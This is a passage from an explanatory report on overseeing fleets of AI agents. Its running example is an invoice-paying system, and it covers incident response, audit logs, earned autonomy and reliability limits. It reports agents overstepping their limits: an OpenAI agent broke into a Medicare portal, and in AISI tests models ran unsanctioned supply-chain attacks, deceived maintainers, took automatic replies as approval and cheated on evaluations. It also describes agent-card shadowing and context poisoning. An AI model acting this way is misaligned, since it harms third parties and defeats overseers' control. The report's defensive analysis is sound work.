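These properties follow almost directly from how Khan and Syed wrote the rules, and depend on trustworthy records and an enforcement point that agents can't bypass. The design doesn't detect compromised agents, cancel actions in progress or reverse completed ones. Khan and Syed support it only with this reasoning and the worked cases. They haven't deployed it or measured its performance, and they say it still needs a direct comparison with a well-configured conventional system.

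### One invoice or the whole fleet

OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority, so that useful work can continue. This is sensible when the company knows where the problem is. If it doesn't, it can compare the costs. Let *p* be the chance that the fault has spread beyond the suspected branch, L the loss if it has and the other agents keep running, and S the cost of stopping them all. Stopping the fleet is cheaper on average when

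*p* × L > S

The payer can send 40,000 euros before the clerk must release more. If a lost morning costs 2,000 euros in late fees and missed discounts, the manufacturer should stop the fleet whenever *p* is above 5 per cent. Early in an incident, few people could be confident that *p* is lower, so the manufacturer should pause all payments first and release groups of invoices as its engineers clear them. A narrower stop makes sense for an agent that only sorts mail, because it can do less damage.

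A sudden stop can cause damage. Suppose everything halts after the payer sends 7,400 euros but before the ledger agent records it. The accounts still show an unpaid invoice, so after the restart the coordinator orders the payment again, and the supplier receives 14,800 euros. The gateway can prevent this by keeping its own list of paid invoices and refusing a second payment.

If the agents are just slow or making minor errors, the company can let them finish their current invoices and accept no new ones. This isn't safe when an attacker may control an agent, so the clerk should then finish the open invoices using the gateway's and the bank's records.

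Software can react faster than the clerk, but OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow actions that the company has approved in advance. For example, software could close the gateway when payments exceed a set rate, but a person would decide which suppliers to ask for money back, because that requires judgment about what happened.

### What the company can undo

Some actions are reversible, meaning the company can restore the earlier state. Others need a compensating action, which offsets the effect without erasing it. For example, a refund returns the money, but the company was without it for a while, and the bank's records show two transfers. An irreversible action has effects that nobody can reliably remove or offset. Disclosure is the clearest case, since deleting a leaked price list from one computer doesn't remove other copies or make anyone forget the prices.

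| Agent and action | Type | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator assigns a task | Reversible until the sub-agent acts | Withdraw the task | Nothing |
| Coordinator saves a note about a supplier | Reversible | Restore the earlier note | Decisions based on the false note |
| Reader or checker opens a confidential file | Irreversible | Prevent further disclosure | Whatever the agent or an attacker has already passed on |
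| Payer pays a real supplier in error | Compensating | Refund, or credit against the next invoice | Delay, fees or a dispute |
| Payer pays a fraudster | Often irreversible in practice | Ask the bank to recall the money | Up to the whole payment |
| Payer renews a contract | Compensating at best | Negotiate a cancellation | A fee, or the full commitment |
| Payer puts confidential prices in a payment reference | Irreversible | Ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient's knowledge |
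| Ledger agent records a wrong payment | Compensating | Add a correcting entry | Both entries, and any report that used the first |

The same tool can therefore produce different types of effect. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that agents can be designed to flag actions that are hard to undo, and that MCP lets a tool's description mark an action as destructive or irreversible. But it warned that no such method is fully reliable, partly because the consequences often depend on information the model lacks. For instance, the payer may have no information showing that a 9,000-euro payment renews a three-year contract. The finance department should classify the actions, and the gateway should enforce its decisions.

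Delaying a payment can make it reversible for a few hours. If the gateway holds the morning's payments until 16:00, the clerk can easily cancel any of them before then. Urgent bills would need an exception, which fraudsters would try to use.

The company also has to undo connected actions in the right order. If a false note led to a wrong payment, it should correct the note first, or the coordinator may use the note again. The company can then recover the money and correct the accounts. An agent that arranges refunds needs limits of its own, because a fraudster could ask it to "return" money that nobody paid.

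### Records that connect a request to an effect

To find out what needs undoing, the company has to trace each payment back to the person who authorised it. The telemetry described earlier covers each step, but records in separate logs can be linked only if they share identifiers. For invoice 2291, the sequence could look like this:

| Record | Kept by | Identifier that links it to the previous record |
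|---|---|---|
| The clerk's grant at 8:00 | Token service | None, because the chain starts here |
| The coordinator's token | Token service | Number of the clerk's grant |
| The payer's token for the invoice | Token service | Number of the coordinator's token |
| Decision to allow the payment | Gateway | Number of the payer's token |
| Confirmation that the money left | Bank | Gateway's payment number |
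| Entry in the accounts | Accounting system | Bank's payment number |

If the gateway doesn't record the payer's token number, an investigator can see that the payer sent 7,400 euros but can't prove which grant allowed it. The gateway should also record the policy it applied and the versions of the model and its instructions.

Investigators also need to trace in the other direction. If they discover a false note about a supplier's bank account, they have to find every payment that relied on it. They can do this only if the harness records which notes the coordinator retrieved for each invoice.

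An attacker might alter the log afterwards. One way to reveal this is to give each record a short code calculated from its contents and the previous code:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is a hash function, which produces a different code if anyone changes its input. Altering an old record therefore changes every later code. An attacker who controls the log could recalculate all the codes, so the company needs to keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else. This method can't reveal a payment that nobody logged, but the company can find one by comparing the gateway's records with the bank statement.

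### Why the model's explanation isn't enough

If an investigator asks the payer why it paid a fraudster, the model will probably give a plausible answer. But it writes that answer the same way it writes any other text, so the answer may not describe what caused the payment. A hijacked agent may repeat the attacker's story. It may also leave out the most important fact, as the CrewAI coding agent did when it reported success.

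The explanation is still useful as a lead. If the payer mentions a letter about a new bank account, the investigator can look for the letter in the mailbox and check in the logs whether the harness gave it to the agent. Anthropic considers the harness the natural place for these logs because every action passes through it.

Engineers can also test the suspected cause by running the payer again with simulated tools. If it requests the fraudulent payment in 18 of 20 runs with the letter and in one of 20 without it, that is much better evidence than the payer's explanation. But the test requires the original inputs and the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

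Keeping all those inputs creates a privacy risk. A complete log of the invoice fleet would include bank details, private remarks in emails, and the names of suppliers' employees. It would be a valuable target for thieves, and an AI agent that helped investigate an incident could leak its contents. Besides redacting what it can, the manufacturer could store full emails separately, let only a few investigators open them, and delete them sooner than the payment records. If it deletes them too soon, though, it may lose evidence before anyone notices a problem.

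### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took almost two months to identify one of its own incidents. In June 2026, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

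| Australian time | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
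| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

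The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident, which its staff discovered only by reviewing billions of past agent runs. A company that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have had little left to review by then.

OpenAI took another 29 days to notify anyone in the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but the portal apparently remained vulnerable during that month. OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning first and the details later. It eventually sent its notice to a mailbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff read it about 36 hours later.

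Revoking credentials would not have contained this incident, because the agent needed no account or password to enter the portal. Only Services Australia could end the access, by fixing the portal. The manufacturer should therefore have direct contacts at its bank and main suppliers, and decide in advance how much evidence it needs to call them.

### When an authorised agent causes harm

The Medicare intrusion fits the usual definition of a security incident because the agent had no permission to enter. The definition in US federal law, which NIST's incident guidance uses, covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Anthropic argues that federal definitions work less well when an agent stays within its permissions.

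Anthropic gives three examples that may fall outside it:

- A user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either one.
- An agent without access to email sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters that it may read.

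In each case, the agent arguably has lawful authority because someone gave it the access it used. Anthropic adds that the harm often lies in an action rather than in the state of some data. All seven sample incidents in NIST's guidance begin with "an attacker". According to the Technology Policy Institute, Microsoft also told NIST that these definitions don't fit.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for the salaries, since the agent was allowed to read every document. It is weaker for the emails, because losing them clearly affects the availability of information. The federal definition also covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies, so a company can bring many of these cases within it by writing a policy against them, but only if it foresees them. Anthropic wants a shared vocabulary that lets developers and companies describe and compare such failures, rather than a definition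 that settles every case.

OpenAI defines an agent incident more broadly, as a failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect. This would cover the subscription renewal if the company judges authority by the assigned task and not just by the payer's permissions. It would also cover an attempted payment to a fraudster that the gateway blocked. OpenAI bases severity on what changed, what is still active and whether other agents may be exposed.

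The federal wording doesn't bind a private manufacturer, but it may still affect one. The Technology Policy Institute expects published NIST standards, even voluntary ones, to influence negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. In slides for a workshop on AI incidents, NIST planned separate work on attacks against AI and on harm from misuse or malfunction. Anthropic's examples seem to fit the second topic better, although NIST emphasized national security and public safety there.

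Companies may not be ready under either definition. Robert Saul, who manages incident response for AWS customers, said in an abstract NIST (2026) published in May that organisations were deploying AI faster than they updated their response plans. OpenAI recommends that each plan specify who responds, how to stop the agent and what must happen before work resumes. It also recommends drills involving a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The manufacturer could add a drill in which the payer renews a subscription, to find out whether anyone reports it as an incident.

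## When has an agent earned more autonomy?

Suppose the payer agent has handled 4,000 invoices without requesting a wrong payment, and the clerk who releases each payment would like to stop doing so. One view is that the clerk can stop, because an agent should get more freedom as it builds a track record. Another is that controls should tighten as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more harm and find ways of acting that nobody foresaw. The two views mostly concern different controls, so a company can largely follow both.

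### The case for earned autonomy

The most detailed scheme is *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance. Its four levels have the names of jobs:

| Level | What the agent may do | Accuracy needed to enter | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | None | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out after a person approves | None | 4 weeks |
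| Senior | Act within set limits and notify people afterwards | Above 95% | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Act alone in an approved field and refer unusual cases to people | Above 99% | Top level |

An agent must pass five gates to earn more autonomy. One gate includes accuracy and time. The other four require the agent to pass security checks, show business value, have no critical incidents at its current level, and get approval from named people. According to Agentic Trust, an unsigned web summary of the framework, a critical incident sends an agent back to the Intern level, three minor incidents lower it by one level, and a change of model restarts the evaluation.

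The main argument for this approach is that supervised work gives a company evidence it can't get any other way. No public benchmark contains the manufacturer's suppliers, contracts or habits. While the clerk releases every payment, the payer's mistakes cost little, and the company learns from each one. Promoting the payer then frees the clerk for harder cases. OpenAI adds that people may turn to less governed tools when controls get in the way of legitimate work.

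The framework's thresholds are weak for an agent that moves money. If the payer makes 1,000 payments a month, 99 per cent accuracy allows ten wrong ones, worth up to 100,000 euros. Minimum periods in weeks also measure experience poorly, since an agent with five tasks a week has done only 40 after eight weeks. For promotion from Junior, the framework measures accuracy by how many recommendations people accept. Tired reviewers approve most requests, so one of them could get an agent promoted by accepting its recommendations without checking them. The framework also doesn't require adversarial testing until the highest level, although a Senior agent already acts without approval.

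The evidence that the framework works is one account of an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent reached the second level. MassiveScale.AI offers training and certification in the framework, so it has an interest in the framework's success.

OpenAI puts less weight on good behaviour, and says teams can consider expanding an agent's powers once they have evidence that its limits work. Before expanding them, teams should write down credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which actions need approval. Evidence about limits is a sounder basis than the agent's conduct, because a payment limit holds even when the agent behaves badly.

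### The case for tightening controls as models improve

An agent's good record may partly reflect what it couldn't do. If the payer never got around the gateway, it may never have tried, or its model may not have been good enough to find a way. A better model can do more with the same permissions.

Capability can also jump between versions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, published in December. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Anyone who had relied on Sol's failures to judge the network safe would have been wrong once the newer models arrived.

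AISI had told the models to attack and disabled their safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore shows what the models can do, but not what a payment agent would choose to do.

OpenAI tightens its own controls on this basis. After judging that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, OpenAI required safeguards against people using the model for attacks and against the model taking unauthorised actions.

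But a rule that tightened every control after every upgrade would give the weakest model the most freedom, even if it made more mistakes and was easier to trick. Companies would then have a reason to avoid better models.

### Which controls each view should govern

A track record is good evidence about familiar work, so companies can use it to set how often a person checks that work in advance. They should base enforced limits, such as which accounts the gateway will pay and which addresses the agent can reach, on the agent's capability. If the payer has a clean record, the clerk might no longer need to approve its routine payments, but it still shouldn't be able to send money to accounts that aren't on the supplier list.

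The Agentic Trust Framework is partly consistent with this view, because it requires the most monitoring for the most autonomous agents. But it also lets Principal agents negotiate their boundaries, within policy, and request temporary extra privileges. This conflicts with the first view, because if a capable agent can argue for wider limits, the company is relying on the agent's judgment in exactly the cases the limits were meant for.

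### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails at a fixed rate *p* and its tasks are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record with 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. At 100,000 tasks a month, that still allows up to 100 failures a month. The true rate could be far lower, but the company would need to run more tasks to find out.

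| Success rate to establish | Clean tasks needed | Time at 1,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 9 days |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 3 months |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 2.5 years |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 25 years |

Some industries require the level of reliability in the last row. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) cites a safety standard for industrial systems that requires the chance of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. No company will wait 25 years to show that an invoice agent meets that standard, and the model would be obsolete long before then. If a task needs that level of safety, most of it has to come from limits outside the model.

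A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the payer would need about 4,700 invoices instead of 3,000 to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent.

A fleet also fails more often than its members. If each of the five invoice agents succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and one failure spoils the invoice, the fleet succeeds

0.99⁵ ≈ 95 per cent

of the time, so about one invoice in 20 goes wrong. For the fleet to reach 99.9 per cent, each agent would need 99.98 per cent. The real figure may be better, because the checker catches some of the reader's mistakes, or worse, if each agent makes the previous one's error look more credible. The manufacturer should therefore keep a record for the whole workflow as well as for each agent.

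The calculation assumes that every failure is noticed. If the clerk checks a random tenth of the 4,000 invoices and finds nothing wrong, the record covers only 400 invoices, and the bound is 0.75 per cent instead of 0.075 per cent.

Tasks are rarely independent either. Suppose the payer's mistakes depend on how a supplier splits its bills into instalments, so the payer gets all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong. If the 4,000 invoices came from 100 suppliers, they provide about as much evidence as 100 independent tasks, and the payer could still get invoices wrong for up to 3 per cent of suppliers.

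A failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as commonly "heavy-tailed", meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. A company can learn little from four thousand small payments about the rare failure that could cost more than all the others combined.

### When the record stops applying

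The bound assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, but a fraudster deliberately chooses an invoice that is different. If none of the 4,000 invoices contained an attack, the record gives no evidence about how the payer handles attacks. The manufacturer can test this by planting some. If the payer resists 60 planted attacks, its failure rate on attacks of that kind is below 5 per cent, but that figure doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

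A **model update** may cause an agent to fail on invoices it used to handle correctly, even if the new model scores higher on every benchmark. Changing the agent's instructions can have the same effect. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still give different results when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning.

**A changed task.** Suppose the manufacturer starts buying from suppliers in Japan. The payer's record with euro invoices doesn't show how it will handle yen, unfamiliar tax rules or a bank holiday in Tokyo. A gradual change is harder to notice. Suppose the payer never fails on easy invoices and fails on 1 per cent of hard ones. If easy invoices fall from 90 to 60 per cent of the work, its overall failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, even though it performs as before on each type.

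An agent's record may come from different conditions than those it will face with more autonomy. While a clerk approves every payment, the clerk's corrections help to keep the accounts clean, so the company should count the paying agent's original requests, including those the clerk refused. A model may also behave differently, for better or worse, when it recognises a test. AISI's researchers suspect that awareness of a simulation drove some of GPT-6 Astra's bad behaviour and partly explains Claude Opus 5.5's good behaviour. Planted invoices should therefore arrive in the normal mailbox, among real ones.

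### How reliable agents are now

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats to see which changes altered the results.

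One of their measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency remained low for all the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

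Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, improved only slightly in 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Recent models do state their confidence more accurately and break the rules of their task less often. Their most common violation on τ-bench is a wrong charge or refund, which is discouraging for anyone planning to automate payments.

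These tests can't establish the reliability a payer needs. Even if an agent completed all 26 τ-bench tasks without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 11 per cent, because repeated runs of a task don't count as new tasks. Each benchmark also used only one harness, and a language model judged the rule violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that rankings of agents change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

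An agent can also score well while behaving badly. AISI said in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A payment agent that used another agent's credential to pay the right supplier would pass a test that checked only the result.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but it may be unacceptable working alone. Their study excluded attacks, so an agent could meet all their standards and still act on a forged invoice.

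Results under attack depend heavily on the attacker's effort. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo's fixed set, but the document attack tailored to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna still infected over a third of its assistants. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and at first thought nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent and succeeded about half the time. That rate is out of date, but the mistaken first judgment is a reason to be cautious about clean test reports.

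### Leaving the task without an attacker

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that AISI and a second testing organisation disclosed such cases on 4 August.

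AISI then tested for the same behaviour in simulations, where agents could not reach any real system. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult challenges on which earlier attempts had failed. They counted how often an agent carried an attack on an outside software project through to its final stage.

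| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July, live internet | Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| July, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsanctioned actions in 1 of 35 runs (3%) |
| July, live internet | Five other models | None found in 44 runs |
| September, simulation | GPT-6 Astra | Complete attack in 29% of runs |
| September, simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Complete attack in 6% of runs |
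| September, simulation | GPT-5.5 | None, in a smaller set of scenarios |

For both tests, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity. In July it had also deliberately opened internet access, and it had no monitor built to watch the runs live. The instructions defined the networks in scope but, as OpenAI points out, didn't explain how agents could use the internet. Some July runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible without going out of scope. The July runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an office agent would do anything similar.

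These cases are still relevant to the payer because no attacker misled the agents. They were trying to finish a hard task after the permitted routes had failed. The payer could face a milder version of this problem when an invoice is due today and the gateway keeps rejecting the account. The payer's instructions should say that sending the invoice to the clerk is an acceptable way to finish.

Clearer instructions help, but they don't replace a limit on what an agent can do. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often acted outside its scope, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

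In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. The same thing can happen in a company if its harness answers agents' questions with a stock message to keep work moving. If the payer asks for approval while the clerk is at lunch, the gateway should keep the payment blocked.

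What a model says it would do is poor evidence too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation. Six of the seven models they compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the target was a real person, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even when the summary of its earlier work included a section telling it not to attack.

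OpenAI, however, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based on its own evaluations, which include a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings could be correct if Astra behaves better on ordinary work but worse when it has no permitted way to complete a hard task. A track record consists mostly of ordinary work, so it would show the improvement but not the worse behaviour on those hard tasks.

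AISI's own error is the best practical argument for tightening controls. It had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Tests based only on known incidents will also be incomplete. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI considers spotting failures that no earlier model has shown to be an open problem.

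### Promoting and demoting the payer

The manufacturer can start with limits that no track record will raise. The gateway pays only accounts on file, refuses any payment above 10,000 euros, and waits for the clerk after every 40,000. Below that ceiling, the payer can have three levels:

1. The clerk approves every payment.
2. The payer makes payments of up to 1,000 euros without approval.
3. The payer makes payments of up to 10,000 euros without approval.

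The length of record needed for each level depends on how much the company is willing to lose. Let N be the number of unapproved payments a month, L the loss from a wrong one, and B the average monthly loss the company accepts. A clean record of *n* invoices limits the failure rate to 3/*n*, so the company needs

*n* ≥ 3 × N × L ÷ B

Suppose the manufacturer makes 1,000 payments a month, accepts a loss of 1,000 euros a month, and assumes, as a worst case, that every wrong payment is for 10,000 euros. If it could recover none of that money, the agent would need 30,000 clean invoices to reach level 3, which would take two and a half years. But the gateway pays only known suppliers, so the company might expect to recover 90 per cent. That would reduce L to 1,000 euros and the requirement to 3,000 invoices, which would take three months.

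For level 2, with 600 small payments a month and a loss of 100 euros each, the formula gives only 180 invoices. The manufacturer should probably ask for at least 300 invoices and a full calendar month, so that the record includes the month-end rush.

An invoice should count towards the record only if the payer's original request was correct, the logs are complete and the supplier's next statement matches the payment. For one invoice in ten, the clerk should decide what to pay before seeing the payer's request, because otherwise a careless approval would count as evidence.

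The payer must also pass tests that ordinary invoices don't provide. Before each promotion, the engineers plant 60 fraudulent or misleading invoices, and the payer must not request a wrong payment on any of them. They also replace its model with a script that requests forbidden payments, and the gateway must block them all. OpenAI recommends response drills before agents get broad autonomy, so the clerk should show that payments can be stopped and the payer's access revoked. The finance director and the payer's technical owner then approve the promotion in writing.

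Demotion should need no meeting. The gateway can lower the payer's level automatically when one of these events occurs:

| Event | Payer's level | Record |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong payment to a real supplier | Down one level | Continues, but level 3 now needs 4,700 invoices |
| A payment to a fraudster, or a planted instruction that the payer follows | All payments stop, then level 1 | Back to zero |
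| A request outside the payer's task, even if the gateway blocks it | Level 1 while engineers find the cause | Back to zero if the payer chose the action without a faulty input |
| A new model version or changed instructions | Level 1 | Back to zero |
| A new tool, data source or place to run | Level 1 until it passes the planted tests again | Back to zero |
| A new kind of invoice, such as one in yen | Level 1 for that kind | Starts at zero for that kind |
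| A gap in the logs or a failed monitor | Level 1 until it works again | Invoices during the gap don't count |

The engineers should also review the fixed limits when they switch to a new model. If the new model is much better at finding software flaws, they should test the gateway and the sandbox against it before it handles any invoices, however accurate it is.

If the vendor releases a model every two months and level 3 takes three months to reach, resetting the record after every update means the payer will never reach it. The manufacturer could stay on the old model for longer, but it would miss improvements, including better resistance to injection. It could also replay 3,000 old invoices through the new model with simulated tools and compare the model's payment requests with the payments that proved correct. The replay would find many ordinary errors within a day. It can't reproduce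 new suppliers or live conditions, so the payer should still handle at least 300 real invoices under the clerk's approval before it moves up a level.

Demotion works only if someone has time to take the work back. At 1,000 payments a month, level 1 requires a clerk to approve about 50 payments each working day, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. If the company has given the clerk other duties, it will be tempted to ignore the event or let the clerk approve everything unread. It should keep those hours available, or let invoices wait until the clerk can get to them.

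The procedure also depends on knowing when the model changes. If a vendor can replace it without notice, several models may have produced the record of 3,000 clean invoices, and the manufacturer can't tell which one will handle the next payment. The manufacturer should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and keep the payer at level 1 if the vendor refuses.

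## Which controls should change at each stage of deployment?

The payer's three levels change only what one agent may do, but a company's bigger steps also change the system around the agent. For example, the manufacturer might start with an assistant that only drafts payments, then let one agent make the payments that the clerk approves. Later it might split the work among the five agents, and finally connect them to its suppliers' agents.

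Each step moves a trust boundary, the line between what the company's systems accept without checking and what they check first. Some controls fail when that line moves, even if nobody has changed them.

### An assistant that drafts

The assistant opens each invoice and fills in a payment form. The clerk then logs in to the bank and sends the payment, so the assistant can't move money. But the clerk now reads the form instead of the supplier's invoice, so the manufacturer can no longer rely on the clerk to notice a strange sender address or a badly copied logo that might reveal a forgery. The manufacturer should show the original invoice beside the form and have ordinary software highlight any bank account that differs from the one on file.

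The hardest choice to reverse is which data to send to the model's provider. The manufacturer can switch providers later, but it can't take back bank details it has disclosed. Since ordinary software compares the accounts, the model doesn't need the supplier files.

The assistant also needs an inventory entry that lists its owner, its purpose and the data it reads. OpenAI puts an inventory first on its checklist for security chiefs and wants it to include pilot projects. Writing the entry for a single assistant takes a few minutes.

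Some of the work may not need a model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including getting rid of low-value processes. If the suppliers behind 700 of the manufacturer's 1,000 monthly invoices can send structured data, ordinary software can process those invoices, and the model has to read only the other 300.

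### One agent that acts with approval

The clerk now presses "approve", and the agent sends the payment through the bank's payment interface. This gives software the authority to pay, although it looks like a small convenience to the clerk.

The bank's login check stops working at this point. When the clerk logged in, the bank sent a code to the clerk's phone, which was evidence that a person was there. A program with a key doesn't need the code, so anyone who gets the key can pay without the clerk. The payment gateway therefore has to enforce the clerk's approval, releasing a payment only if the invoice, amount and account match what the clerk approved. Otherwise, the agent could show the clerk one account and send another to the bank.

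The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, someone could use a forged invoice to trick the agent into treating a payment as too routine to need approval.

The choice of credential will be hard to undo. The quickest option is to reuse a key that the accounting software already has. A year later, a reporting script and two more agents may depend on that key, and nobody can narrow its permissions without risking a failure in one of them. Giving the agent its own identity is easy while there is only one agent. The agencies recommend a separate identity for every agent, a registry of approved agents, and a rule that blocks any agent or key not in the registry.

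### A fleet that acts within limits

When the five agents replace the single one, the trust boundary moves inside the company, because a message from another agent may contain a supplier's text. The fleet needs tokens that are each valid for one task, a running total kept by the token service, and restricted links between agents. Approving every payment becomes impractical as the volume grows, and reviewing each agent separately no longer shows what the agents can do together.

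Other agents may also start to depend on the fleet without anyone deciding they should. In the agencies' hypothetical procurement case, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing department builds an agent that treats a paid invoice as a sign that the supplier is reliable, and so orders more from that supplier. A single wrong payment can then lead to a wrong order, and a review of only the agent that made the payment would miss that order.

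The registry should therefore record who uses each agent's output. The agencies recommend comparing the registry with the agents that are running. If the registry lists five invoice agents but the identity service renewed certificates for seven this week, two agents have no known owner.

The agencies suggest having several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Joint approval offers less protection than it appears to if the agents share a model, since one forged invoice may fool them all. It can also make mistakes harder to trace. The agencies describe a case in which several agents contribute to a payment and nobody can tell from their scattered logs which one caused the error.

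A company can restore approval for every payment in minutes by changing a gateway setting, but finding someone to review the payments may take months. Reassigning the clerk who approved them is therefore harder to reverse than any technical change at this stage. Having someone process a day's invoices by hand each quarter would at least preserve the skill.

### Connecting to a supplier's agent

Suppose the manufacturer connects its coordinator to the steel supplier's agent to settle disputed invoices. A2A's documentation describes agents as typically "opaque", meaning that they don't share their memory or tools. The manufacturer can't check which model the supplier's agent runs on, read its logs or switch it off, so it has to rely on controls it can enforce on its own side.

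*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that engineers in supply chains and financial services used to write custom code for each pairing of agents from different frameworks. That work probably acted as an informal approval step, because an unknown company's agent couldn't connect until someone had done it. A2A removes the work, so the manufacturer now needs an explicit list of partners.

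An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a file that its operator publishes at a standard address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, description, version, skills and connection points, along with a few technical details. The provider's name, the login methods and a signature are optional, so a valid card may leave the manufacturer unsure who runs the agent.

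The skills are loosely defined too. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that a skill is only a name with tags and examples and has no formal meaning. A skill named "Settle disputes" could mean proposing a discount or issuing a binding credit note.

A2A agents log in using methods that companies already have. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists API keys, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, and says the agent that receives a task is responsible for deciding what the caller may do. If the manufacturer's coordinator sends a task to the supplier's agent, that agent decides what the coordinator may do at the supplier. The manufacturer has to set its own rules for anything the supplier's agent asks for in return.

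### What a signature on the card proves

Ghumare describes two attacks through agent cards. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the connection address, so tasks go to the attacker's server. In context poisoning, the descriptions or example prompts in a card contain instructions for the model that reads it.

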